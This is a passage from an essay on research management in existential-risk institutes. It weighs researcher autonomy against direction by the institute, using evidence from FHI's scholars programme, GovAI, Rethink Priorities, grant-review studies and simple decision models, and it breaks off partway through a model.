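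Polanyi objected to steering science towards any purpose other than its own, but he exempted the work of industrial and government laboratories. According to Fehér, he thought that outsiders could set the tasks of applied science without harm, and might even need to. Research on how to contain a laboratory leak looks like applied science. Macrostrategy is harder to classify, since it has a practical purpose but nobody knows in advance what an answer would look like. His argument for letting researchers choose their own work is therefore stronger for an institute's philosophers than for its biosecurity specialists.

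### Visible results and shared standards

The helpers can coordinate only if they can see the puzzle and agree on whether a piece fits. In science, publication makes results visible, and scientists use professional standards to judge what fits. Polanyi listed three standards: plausibility, scientific value (made up of accuracy, importance to the wider system of knowledge and the interest of the subject), and originality. Nobody can apply these across all of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to her own, and Polanyi thought these overlaps formed chains that kept standards consistent from astronomy to medicine.

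Much existential-risk research is hidden from other researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Research Scholars Programme* page mentions that its junior researchers did a significant amount of non-public work. Max Daniel, one of those researchers and later the programme's project manager, thought that some material stayed private only because people exaggerated the danger of spreading it or worried that unpolished work would make them look bad. He accepted that there were sometimes good reasons not to publish. For example, a list of the most dangerous ways to modify a virus should stay private even if sharing it would help researchers coordinate.

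FHI had its lunches in an office it shared with GPI and two other organisations, so researchers there could hear about work that never reached a journal. Researchers in Cambridge or California could not, so Polanyi's conditions probably held better within Oxford than across the field.

The standards are also weak, at least for work outside established disciplines. *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (2020) collects comments from about 11 of the programme's first 19 scholars. One had trained in mathematics, where it was possible to settle whether a proof was valid and a supervisor had suggested which theorem to aim for. At FHI the same scholar could use any method from any discipline, and often could not tell whether a paper was good or whether the work was going at a reasonable pace. The six researchers in Sempere's exercise, who disagreed so widely about the same documents,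 had a similar problem.

Some remedies would not limit researchers' freedom. Daniel suggested a place where people could publish rough drafts without embarrassment, and perhaps double-blind peer review within the community. Neither would help with work that is too dangerous to share, which only a few trusted people can see. If the director is one of them, researchers have a good reason to ask the director what to do next.

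Even if researchers know best which questions are ripe, they may not know which are valuable. Suppose a researcher could work on any of five questions. In a year, she would make 10 units of progress on the one that is ripe, or 2 on any of the others. One question, possibly the same one, is worth 3 per unit of progress, and the rest are worth 1.

- If she can tell only which question is ripe, she makes 10 units of progress with an average value of 1.4 each, for a total of 14.
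- If her director can tell only which question is valuable and assigns it to her, she makes 3.6 units on average, worth 3 each, for a total of 10.8.

The researcher should choose in this case. But if the valuable question is worth 10 per unit, her choice yields 28 on average and the director's yields 36. Their choices yield the same when it is worth 5 per unit, because ripeness also makes a fivefold difference. Knowing which questions are ripe is therefore a reason to let researchers choose only when questions differ more in ripeness than in value. Real questions come in more than two grades, so in practice the researcher and the director would each gain from asking what the other knows.

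### Questions nobody can list yet

Polanyi gave an example of how hard it is to predict what research will be good for. In January 1945, someone on a BBC radio programme asked him and the philosopher Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it and a few months before the first atomic bomb exploded.

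This example is slightly awkward for an opponent of planning, because thousands of people were then building the bomb in one of the most tightly directed research projects in history, and they knew exactly what they were trying to make. The example works better for Einstein in 1905, who could not have been aiming at a bomb. By Polanyi's count, it took another dozen or more major discoveries before anyone could.

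Daniel made a more practical version of the argument for research on how to do the most good. He wanted people to worry less about whether a piece of research was immediately useful for decisions, and more about whether it had isolated a plausibly relevant question and answered it well. Let X be a large question that matters for decisions, such as whether faster economic growth would be good for the long-term future. With the same total effort, a group could produce ten shallow answers to X, or ten thorough answers to smaller questions, Y₁ to Y₁₀, each with some plausible bearing on X. Daniel preferred the thorough answers, even though he thought eight of them might turn out to be useless. He had several reasons:

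- Thorough work on an immediately useful question is usually too hard. It had been easier in the early days of effective altruism, when simpler questions were still open.
- The two useful answers give other people something to build on, and may reveal subquestions that nobody would have found by thinking about X directly.
- Careful work can find uses that its authors never expected. Economic historians who compiled figures on past growth probably did not foresee that people would use them to argue about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive.
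- Governments, companies and academics are more likely to act on work that meets their own standards.

Daniel's example was a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner on economic growth and existential risk. Commenters had debated how much it should change their views on whether growth was good. It had barely changed Daniel's, but he admired how thoroughly it modelled one relevant aspect of the question, and thought he would learn a lot from ten to a hundred papers like it.

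He was writing off the top of his head and expected to say different things after another one to ten hours of thought. On rereading, he found some of his claims flippant and possibly uncharitable. He was recommending a shift from current practice, not a general rule, and he knew that several people whose judgement he respected disagreed with him.

The argument is persuasive about what kind of work to do, but it doesn't directly show who should choose it. A director could divide X into ten subquestions and assign them. But if nobody can tell which two answers will be useful, a director's selection is no better than anyone else's, and the institute might as well let researchers follow their expertise. This case for autonomy is much weaker if the director can rule out even three or four of the useless subquestions.

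Incentives are also a problem. If each subquestion independently has a one-in-five chance of being useful, an institute that pursues ten of them has about an 89% chance of getting at least one useful answer. But a researcher who spends her time on one thorough project has an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. On a two-year contract, she might sensibly pick something safer. Freedom to choose would then fail to produce the work Daniel wanted, unless the institute also promised not to punish researchers for bad luck.

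The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began as part of FHI, is a clear counterexample to the second premise. According to GovAI's *Research Scholar* page, its first agenda, released in 2018, helped shape the new field of AI governance. GovAI is not the most neutral judge of its own influence, but the agenda shows that people can list some of the important questions while a field is still new, though not all of them. In 2018 nobody running FHI's scholars programme could have planned for COVID-19, yet by the end of 2020 scholars had helped to write a study in *Science* on how well different measures reduced transmission in 41 countries, and had advised the Czech and UK governments. A good director could also have moved people onto the pandemic, but the scholars did not have to wait for that.

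### What freedom is worth to scientists

If scientists value freedom, they should be willing to accept lower pay to get it. In a study published in 2004, the economist Scott Stern measured this by looking at biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers at once. He compared the offers that each person received, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which makes comparing salaries across scientists misleading.

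In Stern's study, jobs that let scientists take part in open science, mainly by publishing their results, paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The gap remained when Stern left out academic jobs, but it appeared only in comparisons of offers made to the same person. In *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Williams (2015) groups the study with others on compensating differentials, which are differences in pay that make up for a job's other good or bad features.

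This supports the claim about recruitment, but a scientist could easily have permission to publish without permission to choose a topic, or the reverse. An existential-risk institute that keeps much of its work private offers less of what Stern's biologists accepted lower salaries to get, even if its researchers choose their projects freely.

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also runs competitions for work on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, with about $2 million to $3 million available in each. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) describes how he combined data on the money on offer, how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic, and whether the scientist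 applied. Scientists whose work is further from the topic need a bigger potential reward to apply, so Myers could use the applications to estimate how much money makes up for a given change.

Myers estimated that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change their work by 30%, a common amount of change in his data. No common NIH grant is that large. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier version of the study, in which even a change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

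Myers also measured the effect of the funding by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

These sums are research funds, which pay for laboratories and assistants, not personal bonuses. A philosopher, who needs little equipment, would presumably change topic for much less. Still, the result suggests that redirecting an established specialist is costly for an institute and may not produce a lasting change. This fits the penalty for changing topic that Hill and colleagues found.

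In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the published version of the study, Myers reports that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost, and he does not conclude that funders should leave scientists alone. High switching costs also weaken the case for freedom in one respect, because a researcher who can work on anything may stay on a poor topic simply to avoid them. Myers knew of no grant meant to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories, and he suspected that many were stuck on topics that were easy to fund but less useful to society.

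*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, provides evidence on the quality of freer research. It examines biomedical scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which funds people rather than particular projects. HHMI appointed its investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient about early failure at the first renewal. NIH grants were typically shorter, paid for a specified project, and were harder to renew if the project failed.

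The study compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighting the comparison group to resemble the HHMI group before appointment. The HHMI investigators then published about 40% more papers, and nearly twice as many that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier work.

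This result isn't clear evidence for researcher autonomy, because the NIH scientists wrote their own proposals and so had mostly chosen their own topics too. Unlike them, the HHMI investigators were free to change their minds, but they also had more time, more tolerance of failure and a famous institution behind them. The study can't separate the effects of these advantages, and weighting can't rule out that HHMI was good at spotting people who were about to do well. The study also measured citations, so it doesn't show whether the extra work did more good outside science.

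None of the three studies compares people who chose their project with similar people whose manager assigned it. Together, the studies make it likely that freedom helps an institute recruit and that moving specialists around is costly. They give less support to the claim that letting people choose a question improves their work on it, though many people will find that plausible from their own experience.

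### FHI's Research Scholars Programme

FHI's Research Scholars Programme came about as close as any institution in the field to putting the case for freedom into practice. It gave people early in their careers two-year salaried contracts and let them set most of their own priorities. Applicants had to describe two projects they might pursue, but those accepted did not have to carry out either. Scholars could spend much of their time on work other than research, such as advising governments, running workshops or writing software, provided they chose it with the long-term consequences in mind.

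The Future of Humanity Institute surrounded this freedom with optional and advisory support:

- Scholars met a personal adviser every fortnight to discuss their plans.
- Four times a year they could join a six-week project cycle, choosing a small project and working on it under a supervisor.
- Every quarter they reviewed their progress with an advisory board whose members they had picked themselves.
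- In the second year they took on a major project lasting three to six months, with an emphasis on producing something tangible.

The programme was close to the funding that Myers could not find, since it paid people to explore before they committed to a topic. FHI warned that it might not suit people who already knew what they wanted to work on, because they would probably do better to start immediately alongside experts, perhaps in a PhD. FHI also discouraged people who preferred detailed management or had an opportunity that seemed more valuable.

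According to *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, about 150 people applied in the first round and 9 joined, while about 250 applied in the second and 10 joined. Several scholars said they applied partly for the freedom to explore. However, FHI's summer fellowship also attracted about 300 applicants for 27 places, so Oxford, the salary and FHI's reputation may have drawn applicants as much as the freedom did.

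Scholars' comments on the freedom were mixed, often within a single answer. One liked "the near-total freedom" best, and another valued being personally committed to every project. Others struggled to manage themselves, or said they had plenty of freedom but little guidance. A philosopher missed having senior philosophers as colleagues. One scholar thought the programme had helped much more with personal growth than with career or altruistic impact. The project manager, who selected and lightly edited the comments for prospective applicants, warned that they were probably not representative. The complaints are therefore perhaps more informative than the praise.

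Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020, and the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight. Three took or continued jobs at FHI, in biotechnology, AI safety and running the programme itself. One joined a think tank on emerging technology, another took a postdoctoral fellowship in AI ethics at Oxford, and a third received a $200,000 grant to run a new research institute. The other two went on to further degrees. These are respectable results, and the new institute is the sort of result the programme was meant to produce. But people who had been chosen over more than a hundred other applicants would probably have found respectable jobs without the programme.

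Cotton-Barratt ran the programme without a written theory of change. Apart from the loss of ordinary academic pressure, he suggested that the programme might turn out to have done no good because it was fostering a community that was too inward-looking. Consistent with that worry, one scholar gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in a previous two-year period at another organisation, and concluded that people needed a strong drive of their own to seek contact outside FHI. Another scholar went to the United States every few weeks in some quarters for conferences and workshops, so the isolation may have depended partly on the person.

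Cotton-Barratt hoped scholars would use the time to think seriously about what was possible and then lead a stream of major new projects, so a list of their first jobs would not show whether the programme had succeeded. Asked which period he was aiming at, he chose the next generation, about forty years away, over the next fifteen years. He also had no plans at that point to publish the programme's own assessments, because the group was small and he wanted to protect scholars' privacy. Outsiders can therefore judge the programme only by its plausible design and some good publications, without a comparison group.

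### GovAI's scholar post

GovAI later created a Research Scholar post with a similar name and a similar promise of freedom, but more supervision.

| | FHI's Research Scholars Programme | GovAI's Research Scholar post |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Two years | One year, not renewable |
| Range of topics | Almost anything with a case based on long-term effects | A broad range within AI governance |
| Regular guidance | A personal adviser every fortnight, and a supervisor for some projects | A research supervisor, typically every week or two, plus a mentor and a research manager |

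The narrower field makes supervision more useful, because a supervisor at GovAI probably knows something about whatever the scholar chooses. A narrower field would also have helped the philosopher at FHI who wanted senior colleagues in the same subject. GovAI looks for people who can already evaluate and prioritise projects by their impact, whereas FHI set out mainly to develop that skill. GovAI's scholars have only a year, which leaves less time to learn it.

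Researchers with significant experience in AI governance can apply instead to be Research Fellows, on renewable two-year contracts. GovAI expects fellows to spend less effort exploring careers and more on existing or planned lines of work. This roughly reverses the order Polanyi recommended, in which novices submit to authority and mature scientists have no superior. One likely reason is that the scholar post also serves as a trial. The institute can see what scholars choose to do during their year of free choice, and they can apply for a fellowship when it ends.

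## The case for direction by the institute

The opposing argument, for having an institute choose its researchers' projects, has five premises:

1. Projects differ greatly in how much good they would do.
2. The projects that interest a researcher, or would advance her career, are often not the ones that would most reduce risk.
3. An institute can tell better projects from worse ones in advance.
4. Some work pays off only if several people coordinate.
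5. An institute owes its donors a reason for what it does with their money.

Premises 1 to 3 support direction only if all three are true. If projects hardly differed in value, choosing well would gain little. If researchers already picked the best projects, a director could not improve on their choices. If nobody could tell which projects were best, direction would only replace one person's guess with another's. Even if one of these premises were false, the need to coordinate and the duty to donors could each justify some direction.

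### How institutes choose projects

In 2023 the Existential Security Team at Rethink Priorities published a list of 20 projects that it thought might be especially promising for reducing existential risk. The team was looking for projects it might help to launch. Three researchers spent about 100 hours on the process between them:

1. The team gathered about 300 ideas, roughly a fifth from its own brainstorming and the rest from other people.
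2. Three researchers rated the ideas with a weighted factor model, taking about two minutes per idea. In a model of this kind, raters score each idea on several criteria, multiply each score by a weight for how much that criterion matters, and add up the results.
3. One or two trusted specialists in the relevant fields looked at the top ideas and picked out any that seemed especially good or bad.
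4. One researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, using the same criteria, and another checked the reasoning.
5. One researcher drew up the public list, leaving out sensitive projects, and proposed a top five for the rest of the team to assess.

The top five included improving security at leading AI companies and finding buyers for technologies that protect against pandemics, such as ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air.

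The team acknowledged that its list was rough. It estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another five to ten hours of work, which was about the rate in its previous round. At that rate, it would drop about eight of the 20 ideas, and if the outcomes were independent, the chance of keeping all of the top five would be only about 8%. The team also expected that some ideas it had left out were much better than it realised, and it thought the value of any project depended heavily on who ran it. AI dominates the list because the team's researchers believed that it accounts for a large majority of existential risk. Raters with other views might have produced a very different list.

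One of the 20 ideas was an institute that would employ independent researchers, give them the usual support, and let them keep setting their own agendas. A team that ranked projects centrally therefore concluded that giving researchers more autonomy might be among the best things to fund.

Rethink Priorities' staff set most of its wider research agenda collectively. Researchers can still enlarge a project, turn it into something else, or drop it if it proves intractable. Marcus Davis, the organisation's co-chief executive, said its choice of projects depends heavily on the nature of the project, how well it fits the organisation, and what other people are working on. Rethink Priorities may therefore decline an idea that it thinks someone should pursue.

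The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) directed research more lightly, by publishing an agenda for each of its three disciplines. Part of its mission was to persuade other academics to work on the same questions, and according to GPI, its working paper series included papers by outside scholars as well as its own staff. The agendas left people free to disagree about the answers. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for strong longtermism, roughly the view that effects on the far future matter most when we choose what to do. Their colleague David Thorstad published papers challenging the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. The agendas are still available to anyone who wants to continue the work.

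Forethought, a small group that has studied AI macrostrategy since mid-2024, has a common agenda but also promises its researchers freedom. At its launch it named two lines of research, one on preparing for very fast AI-driven technological change and one on reaching an excellent future, not just avoiding catastrophe. It wasn't confident that these were the best ways to frame the work, and it encouraged senior researchers in particular to follow their instincts about what mattered. According to its *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement, senior fellows set their own direction, while research fellows collaborate with and support others as they develop their own. Forethought expects research fellows to spend 20% to 50% of their time exploring their own ideas. GovAI, by contrast, gives its newcomers the most room to explore.

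Forethought also welcomes people with their own agendas, including people who want to show where its existing work is wrong, provided they help with its mission. The institute has set the mission and suggested some projects, but a senior researcher can ignore the suggestions.

### How much projects differ

In Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, participants rated the most valuable document they compared an average of 7.6 orders of magnitude above the least valuable, or about 40 million times as valuable. The gap was 5.1 orders of magnitude for one participant and 12.6 for another.

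These figures overstate how much the projects a director chooses between differ in value. The documents ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and no institute has to choose between projects like those. A commenter cited an argument that charities within one field probably differ in cost-effectiveness by less than a factor of about five. One participant replied that the extreme gaps were easy to explain. A short wiki entry might have 100,000 times fewer readers than a famous book, concern an issue a thousand times less important, and make a thousand times fewer new points, for a combined difference of 11 orders of magnitude. That reasoning supports a huge gap between the entry and the book, but it is little evidence of one between two proposals from competent colleagues who study the same risk.

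NIH grants for medical research are a better comparison, because they had all already won a competition. In a large sample, the median grant led to publications with 116 citations in total, while the mean was 291 and the standard deviation was 574. Citations are a poor proxy for reductions in risk, but they suggest that large differences between projects remain even after a funder has removed the weakest proposals.

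Projects probably do differ greatly in their results, but this supports direction only as far as an institute can predict the differences before the work begins. Lottery tickets also differ enormously in what they pay out, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will win. Another commenter on Sempere's exercise had little intuition for the impact of research, because most of it depends on whether particular things happen later, such as a funder changing one decision after reading a report.

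Some people who want to improve science think its reformers neglect these differences. Reformers have worked hard on reproducibility, the proper use of statistics, and open data. This work improves the quality of research, but it doesn't make a useless question worth answering. On this view, reformers avoid priorities because ranking questions means arguing about values, which is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks science should be neutral or that scientists should be free.

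This description of the movement is too sweeping. Lakens (2025), a psychologist and prominent reformer, has argued that scientists need to coordinate partly so that they can set priorities. One risk of discussing priorities openly is that the most influential people may rank questions by values the critics would like even less. That risk is smaller inside an existential-risk institute, where everyone has already accepted a mission. Staff can argue about which project would reduce existential risk most without first agreeing on what science is for.

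### Interesting work and useful work

A researcher may choose a project because it fascinates her or would help her win a permanent post, but such a project might do little to reduce risk. Checking other people's work is a plausible example of something useful that few researchers would choose for these reasons. Rethink Priorities' list includes a project to find errors in influential research by effective altruist organisations, which gets relatively little formal scrutiny. Another proposal was to evaluate past grants independently. The team worried, though, that people good enough to do either job might do more good by making grants or doing research themselves. A director who assigned someone to check reports for six months would have to be sure that this person couldn't do more good in another role.

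People who apply to an existential-risk institute usually care about its mission already, so their interests are more likely to be useful to it than those of academics in general. But they also need jobs when their contracts end. GPI's predoctoral programme in economics placed people at Stanford, Chicago and MIT, among other universities, and anyone hoping to follow them had a good reason to write papers that academic economists would admire. This mostly suited GPI's mission, because the institute wanted academics to take its questions seriously. At an institute that exists to advise health ministries, the same incentives would draw researchers away from that work.

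Directors, like researchers, have incentives that can distort the agenda. They have to raise money and protect the institute's reputation, and they may have favourite theories. If they choose whatever is easiest to fund, the agenda will still be distorted, but in a different way. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing its criteria for choosing research, so that staff and outsiders can at least challenge them.

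### What picking the best of ten is worth

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Suppose a director forecasts the value of ten candidate projects, and let *r* be the correlation between the forecasts and the projects' true values. It is 1 if the forecasts are perfect and 0 if they are worthless. Assume that forecasts and true values both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and that the relationship between them is equally strong across the whole range.

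1. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
2. A forecast one standard deviation above the mean predicts a true value only *r* standard deviations above it, because part of any high forecast is error.
3. Choosing the project with the highest forecast therefore gains about 1.54 × *r* standard deviations of true value, compared with choosing at random.

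The gain is 0.31 standard deviations if *r* is 0.2 and 0.77 if *r* is 0.5. With only two projects to compare, the one with the higher forecast would really be better 56% of the time if *r* is 0.2 and 67% of the time if *r* is 0.5.

A director gains more from better forecasts than from a longer list of ideas. The highest of 300 draws is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a director with an *r* of 0.2 and 300 ideas would gain about 0.58 standard deviations. That is less than a director with an *r* of 0.5 would gain from ten ideas. Asking several people is an easy way to improve the forecasts. If three raters each have an *r* of 0.2, and their ratings correlate 0.2 with one another, the average of their ratings has an *r* of about 0.29. The gain from ten projects then rises from 0.31 to 0.45, though it rises less if the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

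The comparison so far has been with choosing at random, which is unfair to researchers. Let *c* be the correlation between how much a project attracts a researcher and how valuable it is. A researcher who picks the most attractive of the ten projects gains 1.54 × *c*. The director's choice is better only if *r* is larger than *c*, so whether a weak forecast justifies direction depends on *c*, which can differ between institutes.

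Direction also has to make up for any output lost when a researcher works on a project she didn't choose. Suppose projects are worth 10 on average per unit of progress, with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the largest share of her output she could lose before direction stopped being worthwhile.

| Accuracy of the director's forecasts | If the researcher's choice is no better than chance (*c* = 0) | If her choice tracks value slightly (*c* = 0.2) |
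|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.2 | 13% | 0% |
| *r* = 0.5 | 28% | 17% |

Moving specialists to new topics seems to be so costly that a director with an *r* of 0.2 would have little reason to overrule an established researcher. A newcomer has less to lose by switching and may also have a lower *c*.

These figures change if a few projects are worth far more than the rest. Suppose that the logarithms of the projects' values follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of ten, and that the forecasts have a correlation of *r* with those logarithms. The chosen project is then worth, on average, about 1.9 times as much as the average project if *r* is 0.2, and 3.9 times as much if *r* is 0.5. But a few enormous successes account for most of that gain. With an *r* of 0.2, the chosen project has only about a one-in-five chance of being worth more than the average project. An institute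 that starts two projects a year could choose as well as anyone can and still see no benefit after several years. Most of the extra gain also disappears if raters recognise solid work but overlook the rare breakthrough.

### What grant scores predict

Nobody has measured *r* for research on existential risk, because nobody can observe how much a project reduced the chance of extinction. The closest large body of evidence comes from grant review, where funders record experts' scores and can later count publications and citations.

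In *Big names or big ideas* (reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*), Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Expert committees had scored each application from 0 to 100, with lower scores for better applications. Among grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 19.6% fewer citations. The difference was still 14.8% after Li and Agha also controlled for the applicant's publications, experience, earlier grants and institution, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs.

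The scores were more informative about exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse went with 22.1% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. This gives some hope of picking rare successes, but better scores did not predict fewer papers with very few citations.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Among these, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations (*r*² = 0.0078). Given a random pair of grants, one with above-median citations and one with below-median citations, the scores ranked them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% led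 to no citations. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall suggested that reviewers could identify the top fifth of applications and let a lottery choose among them.

The two studies differ partly because they cover different ranges of proposal quality, and it is easier to tell a strong proposal from a poor one than to rank strong proposals. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) suggests that reviewers may be able to recognise the top 2% and the weak applications but not to rank those between about 2% and 20%, where most funders have to set their cutoff. It adds that reviewers may agree about the top 2% only because famous applicants attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha's controls make it less likely that fame is the full explanation, though they can't rule it out.

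They also measured different things. Li and Agha reported how average results change with the score, while Fang and colleagues emphasised how much of the variation the scores explain. In the reanalysis, each extra point on the score went with 9.6 fewer citations. Ten points therefore meant 96 fewer, a third of the mean for the full sample, yet the scores explained almost none of the variation between individual grants because grants with the same score varied so much. A difference of 96 citations would be noticeable to a funder making thousands of grants, but probably not to a director choosing three projects for next year.

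An *r*² of 0.0078 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Because this figure covers only the top fifth of applications, it understates how well reviewers could sort all of them. If the bell-curve assumptions held throughout, a correlation of 0.09 in the top fifth would imply one of about 0.19 across all applications. This estimate is crude, and citations don't follow a bell curve, but 0.2 seems a more realistic value of *r* than 0.5 for a director choosing among proposals of mixed quality. If the institute has already rejected the poor ones, 0.09 may be more accurate, and picking the best of ten would then gain only about 0.14 standard deviations.

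Neither study could follow projects that the NIH rejected. Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj (2024), in *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions*, tried to correct for this using 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They modelled which proposals won funding and used that model to adjust their estimates of how well scores predicted results. They measured each reviewer's expertise by comparing the proposal's text with the reviewer's earlier publications.

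Overall, reviewers' scores predicted later results weakly at best. Only reviewers who knew the specific subject gave strongly predictive scores. They were generally right when they gave a proposal a bad score, but they often overrated proposals they liked. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* had more influence over the decisions, but their scores were no more predictive than anyone else's.

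A distinguished director may not be a good judge of projects outside their own subject. An institute would do better to consult specialists, and to trust them more when they want to stop a project than when they want to start one. The researcher who proposed the project may be the best-informed specialist, but she is also the person most likely to overrate it.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, many of which later appeared elsewhere, and asked which ones the organisers should have accepted if they had had about 10% more places. Papers chosen by the reviewers' average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher in citations than papers chosen by lottery. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did was no better than a lottery. Wang could trace citations for only about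 70% of the papers. The reviewers were also judging finished work, which should be easier than judging a plan.

The result supports averaging several people's ratings, as Rethink Priorities did, rather than backing one enthusiast. It applies less clearly when the enthusiast would do the work herself, because her enthusiasm also affects how hard she tries.

Reviewers' disagreement limits what any single ranking can achieve. Wang cites a study of Australian grants in which 59% of the 620 successful applications would sometimes have failed with a different set of reviewers. Individual researchers can also be inconsistent when they estimate the value of work on existential risk. In Sempere's exercise, one participant's chain of comparisons implied that one document was 400 times as valuable as another, but he put the ratio at 33 when he compared the two directly.

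Leaders can sometimes improve on expert reviewers' scores by overruling them. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had scores worse than 50, but NIH staff funded them anyway, and they did better than their scores would suggest. The staff made very few such exceptions and probably had specific reasons for each, so this is better evidence for occasional well-informed exceptions than for having a director pick every project.

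### Work that needs several people

Some projects are worthless unless enough people take part. Suppose four researchers could build a database of laboratory accidents worth 100, but it would be worth nothing if any of them stayed out. Working alone, each would produce something worth 10, for a total of only 40.

A researcher who cares only about the total should join if there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the other three will all join. If she thinks each of them has a 40% chance of joining and they will decide independently, the chance that all three join is 6.4%, so she should work alone. If all four reason this way, nobody builds the database, even though they would all prefer to have it. More generally, Lakens argues that the more the parts of a problem depend on one another, the more coordination it needs. He adds that coordination lets people specialise, since nobody can become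 expert in everything in the time available.

The four researchers could often coordinate well enough by talking to each other, and scientists do arrange such things for themselves. Lakens gives the example of consensus conferences, which the NIH first organised and health researchers now run on their own. But talking doesn't commit anyone to finishing the work. If the database takes three years and one of the four gets a better offer after 18 months, the others lose their work unless someone can hire a replacement. An institute can commit to doing that more easily than four individuals can.

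An institute can also pool money for work that no outside funder has asked for. Rethink Priorities spent several years studying moral weight, meaning how much the welfare of different species should count. According to Davis, the work would not have happened when it did if the organisation had not insisted on its value. Open Philanthropy contributed $330,000 between 2021 and 2023. Rethink Priorities spent about $603,000 more on the public part of the work, using money from individual donors and unrestricted funds.

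Coordination may also mean keeping people out. Rethink Priorities thought that helping AI companies agree on safety standards was one of the five most promising projects, but it wanted only a few well-placed people to attempt it, because extra participants could easily make agreement harder. For a project like this, an institute needs the power to exclude researchers more than the power to assign them. Coordination therefore justifies binding commitments on some large or delicate projects, but it gives a director no reason to choose the topic of a paper that one person can write alone.

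### What an institute owes its donors

A donor who gives money to reduce existential risk can reasonably ask why the institute spent it on one project rather than another. The researcher's interest in the project is a poor answer, and a ranking with published criteria is a better one. Rethink Priorities shared its list partly to show prospective funders how it chose projects.

The duty to give reasons can distort the choice, however, because some good projects are hard to justify in advance. Davis describes a simple model with three types of research:

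- Big considerations, such as whether insects can suffer, which could change many decisions but may well change none.
- New charities or interventions that someone could take up.
- Analysis intended to influence a decision that is already pending.

He thinks it is far easier to connect the second and third types with changes in behaviour. Work on big considerations can be hard to connect with any particular change, even after it is finished. An institute that approved only projects with a convincing story for donors would tend to drop this kind of work, which includes much of macrostrategy. Rethink Priorities tries to reserve some time for it. Such projects were a minority of its work by number, but they took longer, so they may have made up a larger share of its hours than of its projects.

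Donors may also be satisfied with a reason to trust the people involved. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, for example, can point to how it selects its scientists. Forethought promised its researchers intellectual autonomy when it launched. Two wealthy donors had already given it enough money to run until about March 2026, and they presumably knew they were not funding a fixed list of papers. An institute that promises autonomy must still explain its hiring and eventually show that the freedom produced something worthwhile.

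Donors who want more control can restrict their gifts to a cause. Davis expects a restricted donation to raise Rethink Priorities' long-run spending on that cause by roughly the amount given, because the organisation plans its budget around what it can raise. The donor still doesn't choose the projects within that cause. Rethink Priorities told prospective funders that it was not committing to the projects on its list, since it might work on confidential ones and expected its priorities to change as it learned more.

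## How the answer changes with the stage of research

An institute may do better to give researchers freedom early in a project and direct them later. Someone exploring a new question often can't say what a useful answer would look like, while someone finishing a policy proposal may know exactly what remains to be done but prefer other work. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models this idea mathematically. It compares universities with companies, but an institute can use the same calculation to decide when to direct its staff.

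### The price of direction

In the model, a line of research has several stages and is worth nothing unless every stage succeeds. At each stage, a researcher can take a useful approach, which has some chance of completing the stage, or another approach, which has none. She may prefer the other because it is more interesting or prestigious. Neither she nor her employer knows which she will prefer until she has studied the problem, so the employer can't just hire people who will prefer the useful one.

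Let *p* be the chance that the useful approach completes the stage, and *W* the project's value once the stage is complete. Let *a* be the chance that a researcher who is free to choose prefers the useful approach, *w* her basic pay, and *z* the extra pay needed to make up for having to take an approach she likes less.

1. A free researcher accepts *w* and takes the useful approach with probability *a*. Her work is worth *apW* − *w* on average.
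2. A directed researcher always takes the useful approach, but there is a chance of 1 − *a* that she will dislike it. She therefore asks for a premium of (1 − *a*)*z* in advance, and her work is worth *pW* − *w* − (1 − *a*)*z*.
3. Direction is better when the extra value exceeds the premium: (1 − *a*)*pW* > (1 − *a*)*z*, which simplifies to *pW* > *z*.

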